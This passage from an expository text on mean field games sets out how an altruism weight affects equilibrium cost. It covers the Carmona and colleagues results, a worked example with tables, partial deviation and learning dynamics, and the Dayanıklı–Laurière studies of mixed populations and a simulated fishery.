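Carmona and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and changes continuously with α when each player's interaction cost is the average of φ(x − x′) over the other players' states x′, where φ is convex and symmetric, so players want to stay close together. With this cost, the marginal harm H_f equals ∂f/∂x, so an altruist of weight α behaves like a selfish player whose interaction costs are 1 + α times as high.

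The result extends to other costs under conditions similar to the earlier ones for finitely many players, namely monotone marginal costs and a convex average cost. Under these conditions, the average cost again cannot rise as α increases.

A different condition, due to Lasry and Lions, covers many games in which players dislike crowds. It requires that for any two distributions m and m′,

∫ (f(x, m′) − f(x, m)) d(m′ − m)(x) ≥ 0,

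and likewise for g. In words, when the population shifts from m to m′, costs rise more, on average, where people have arrived than where they have left. Under this condition, Carmona and colleagues prove that an equilibrium at a higher weight never has a higher average cost than one at a lower weight. Their proof combines two inequalities as before, but C doesn't have to be convex, because each player compares whole rules and not just small changes.

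Neither condition implies the other. If each player's cost is the average squared distance to the other players, the Lasry–Lions integral is −2 times the squared difference between the average states of the two distributions being compared, so the Lasry–Lions condition fails. But this game has a potential, and the average cost still falls as α rises.

Li, Zhang and Zhao (2016), in *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games*, show that when the interaction cost increases with the average state in a suitable sense, even a selfish equilibrium solves a convex welfare problem. This doesn't make selfish play efficient in our sense, because the welfare function has to be chosen to fit the equilibrium, much as a potential function is, and it generally differs from the total cost.

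### An example with explicit solutions

In Carmona and colleagues' example, each player has a running cost of ½(X_t² + u_t²) and a final cost of ½(X_T − qM)², where X is the player's state and M is the population's average final state. With q = −3, T = 1, noise σ = 1 and a starting state of 10 for everyone, the final cost is ½(X_T + 3M)². Everyone gains if the average is low, but a selfish player ignores her effect on it.

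Their solutions for the two extremes extend to any weight. The average final state is

M = 10/(cosh T + (1 − q)(1 − αq)·sinh T),

and with these numbers the average cost is about 64.06 + 8.66(M − 0.49)².

| Weight α | Average final state | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.60 | 74.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.02 | 66.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 64.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 64.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 64.1 |

A weight of 0.25 achieves 77 per cent of the possible saving. As on Pigou's roads, the last steps towards full altruism bring little.

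### Leaving the social optimum

Carmona and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which everyone follows the optimal rule and a single player starts to act selfishly. The amount she saves is the *price of instability*. In the example, her cost falls from 64.1 to 56.5, so the price is about 7.5.

They show that this saving is at least a constant times the average squared harm that the optimal rule takes into account and a selfish player ignores, so it is zero only if that harm vanishes throughout. If the harm doesn't vanish, the formula for Y_t implies that no weight below 1 makes the optimum an equilibrium. A small price of instability doesn't guarantee that selfish play is nearly efficient, since the cost may still rise a great deal once everybody deviates.

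Next, a fraction p of the population deviates. These players minimise their own cost given the actual distribution, while the rest keep to the original plan, even though it is no longer the best response. Carmona and colleagues call the result a *p-partial mean field equilibrium*. At p = 1 it is the selfish equilibrium, but at p = 0 a single deviator plays selfishly while everyone else follows the plan.

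| Share of deviators p | Cost to a deviator | Cost to a follower | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 56.5 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 0.1 | 59.7 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| 0.25 | 63.7 | 67.9 | 66.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| 0.75 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 72.6 |
| 1 | 74.7 | – | 74.7 |

When up to about 27 per cent of players deviate, the deviators do better than they would if everyone followed the plan. When more deviate, they do worse than at the optimum but still better than the followers, so none has a reason to return to the plan. Under the Lasry–Lions condition, the equilibrium is unique for each p and the costs change continuously, so there is always a share at which a deviator's cost equals the cost at the optimum.

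### Players who don't know how many have left

The p-partial equilibrium assumes deviators can predict the final distribution. Carmona and colleagues also consider short-sighted players who repeat the game. In each round, some of the remaining followers leave the plan. All deviators then choose the best response to the distribution they saw in the previous round, without knowing how many others have left.

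If this process settles down, it reaches the p-partial equilibrium for the share who eventually leave. If the same positive fraction of the remaining followers leaves in every round, this is the selfish equilibrium. In the example, Carmona and colleagues prove convergence if

(|q|/2)·(1 − e^(−2T)) < 1.

With our numbers the left side is 1.30, so the condition fails. Convergence then depends on how many people deviate. Deviators who saw an average final state of M in the last round aim for an average of 3.68 − 1.30M in the next. If half of the population deviates at once and the others stay, the population average goes from 0.49 to 1.77, 0.94, 1.48 and 1.13, and settles at 1.26. If everyone deviates at once, it goes to 3.04, −0.27, 4.02 and −1.54, and the swings keep growing. The average converges only if less than about 77 per cent of the population deviates.

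A second version of the algorithm, *fictitious play*, divides the deviators equally among all the rules computed so far. Carmona and colleagues expect it to converge under a monotonicity condition. In the example, if everyone leaves, the averages are 3.04, 1.39, 1.55 and 1.58, approaching the selfish value of 1.60.

### Partly altruistic people or a partly altruistic population?

Two later papers extend both constructions. *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2024) solves versions with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) allows more general costs and dynamics. In both models λ multiplies the selfish part, so α = 1 − λ, although the 2024 paper at one point describes the endpoints the other way round.

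The 2025 paper also proves that the solution for a continuum of players is nearly an equilibrium for N players when N is large, if each player responds partly to the population and partly to the probability distribution of her own state. This setup is simpler than the one in the earlier conjecture, which has N groups.

For mixed populations, Dayanıklı and Laurière let the cooperative players adapt to the selfish ones instead of following a plan made for a fully cooperative population. The cooperative players minimise only their own group's average cost, whereas altruists would count everybody's cost. This difference matters in our example, where each row below shows a different way for a population to be "half altruistic".

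| Population | Average final state | Cost to the cooperative half | Cost to the selfish half | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has weight 0.5 | 0.75 | – | – | 64.6 |
| Half have weight 1, half have weight 0 | 0.75 | 77.9 | 60.2 | 69.1 |
| Half minimise their own group's cost | 1.12 | 71.7 | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| Half keep to the original plan | 1.26 | 71.3 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

The first two populations reach the same average state, but in the second the altruists do most of the work, and with quadratic costs such an unequal division raises the total cost. The cooperative group in the third row adapts to the selfish players but ends up slightly worse off than if it had kept to the original plan, because the selfish players respond by doing less.

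Dayanıklı and Laurière find a similar advantage for equal weights in a simulated fishery. Fishers adjust their effort over time, the price falls as the total catch rises, and the fish stock starts at 70 per cent of the level it would reach without fishing. Dayanıklı and Laurière consider a stock below 30 per cent of that level a concern for management. The stock falls below this threshold when fishers are selfish, but stays around 50 per cent when they cooperate fully.

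If all fishers are equally altruistic, a weight of 0.3 is enough to keep the stock above the line. In a mixed population, the stock falls below the line when half of the fishers are cooperative and half are selfish, but stays above it when 70 per cent are cooperative. The cooperative fishers reduce their effort to protect the stock, and the selfish ones take advantage by fishing more. These results come from one set of parameters, and the proofs that a unique equilibrium exists cover only short time horizons.

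In *Extended Mean Field Control Games with Moment Interactions*, Cao, Laurière and colleagues (2026) study competition among infinitely many groups, each with infinitely many cooperating members. They extend this class of games, which includes the interpolated games, to costs that depend on people's average actions as well as their states. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of inferring the players' altruism weight in a game with linear dynamics.
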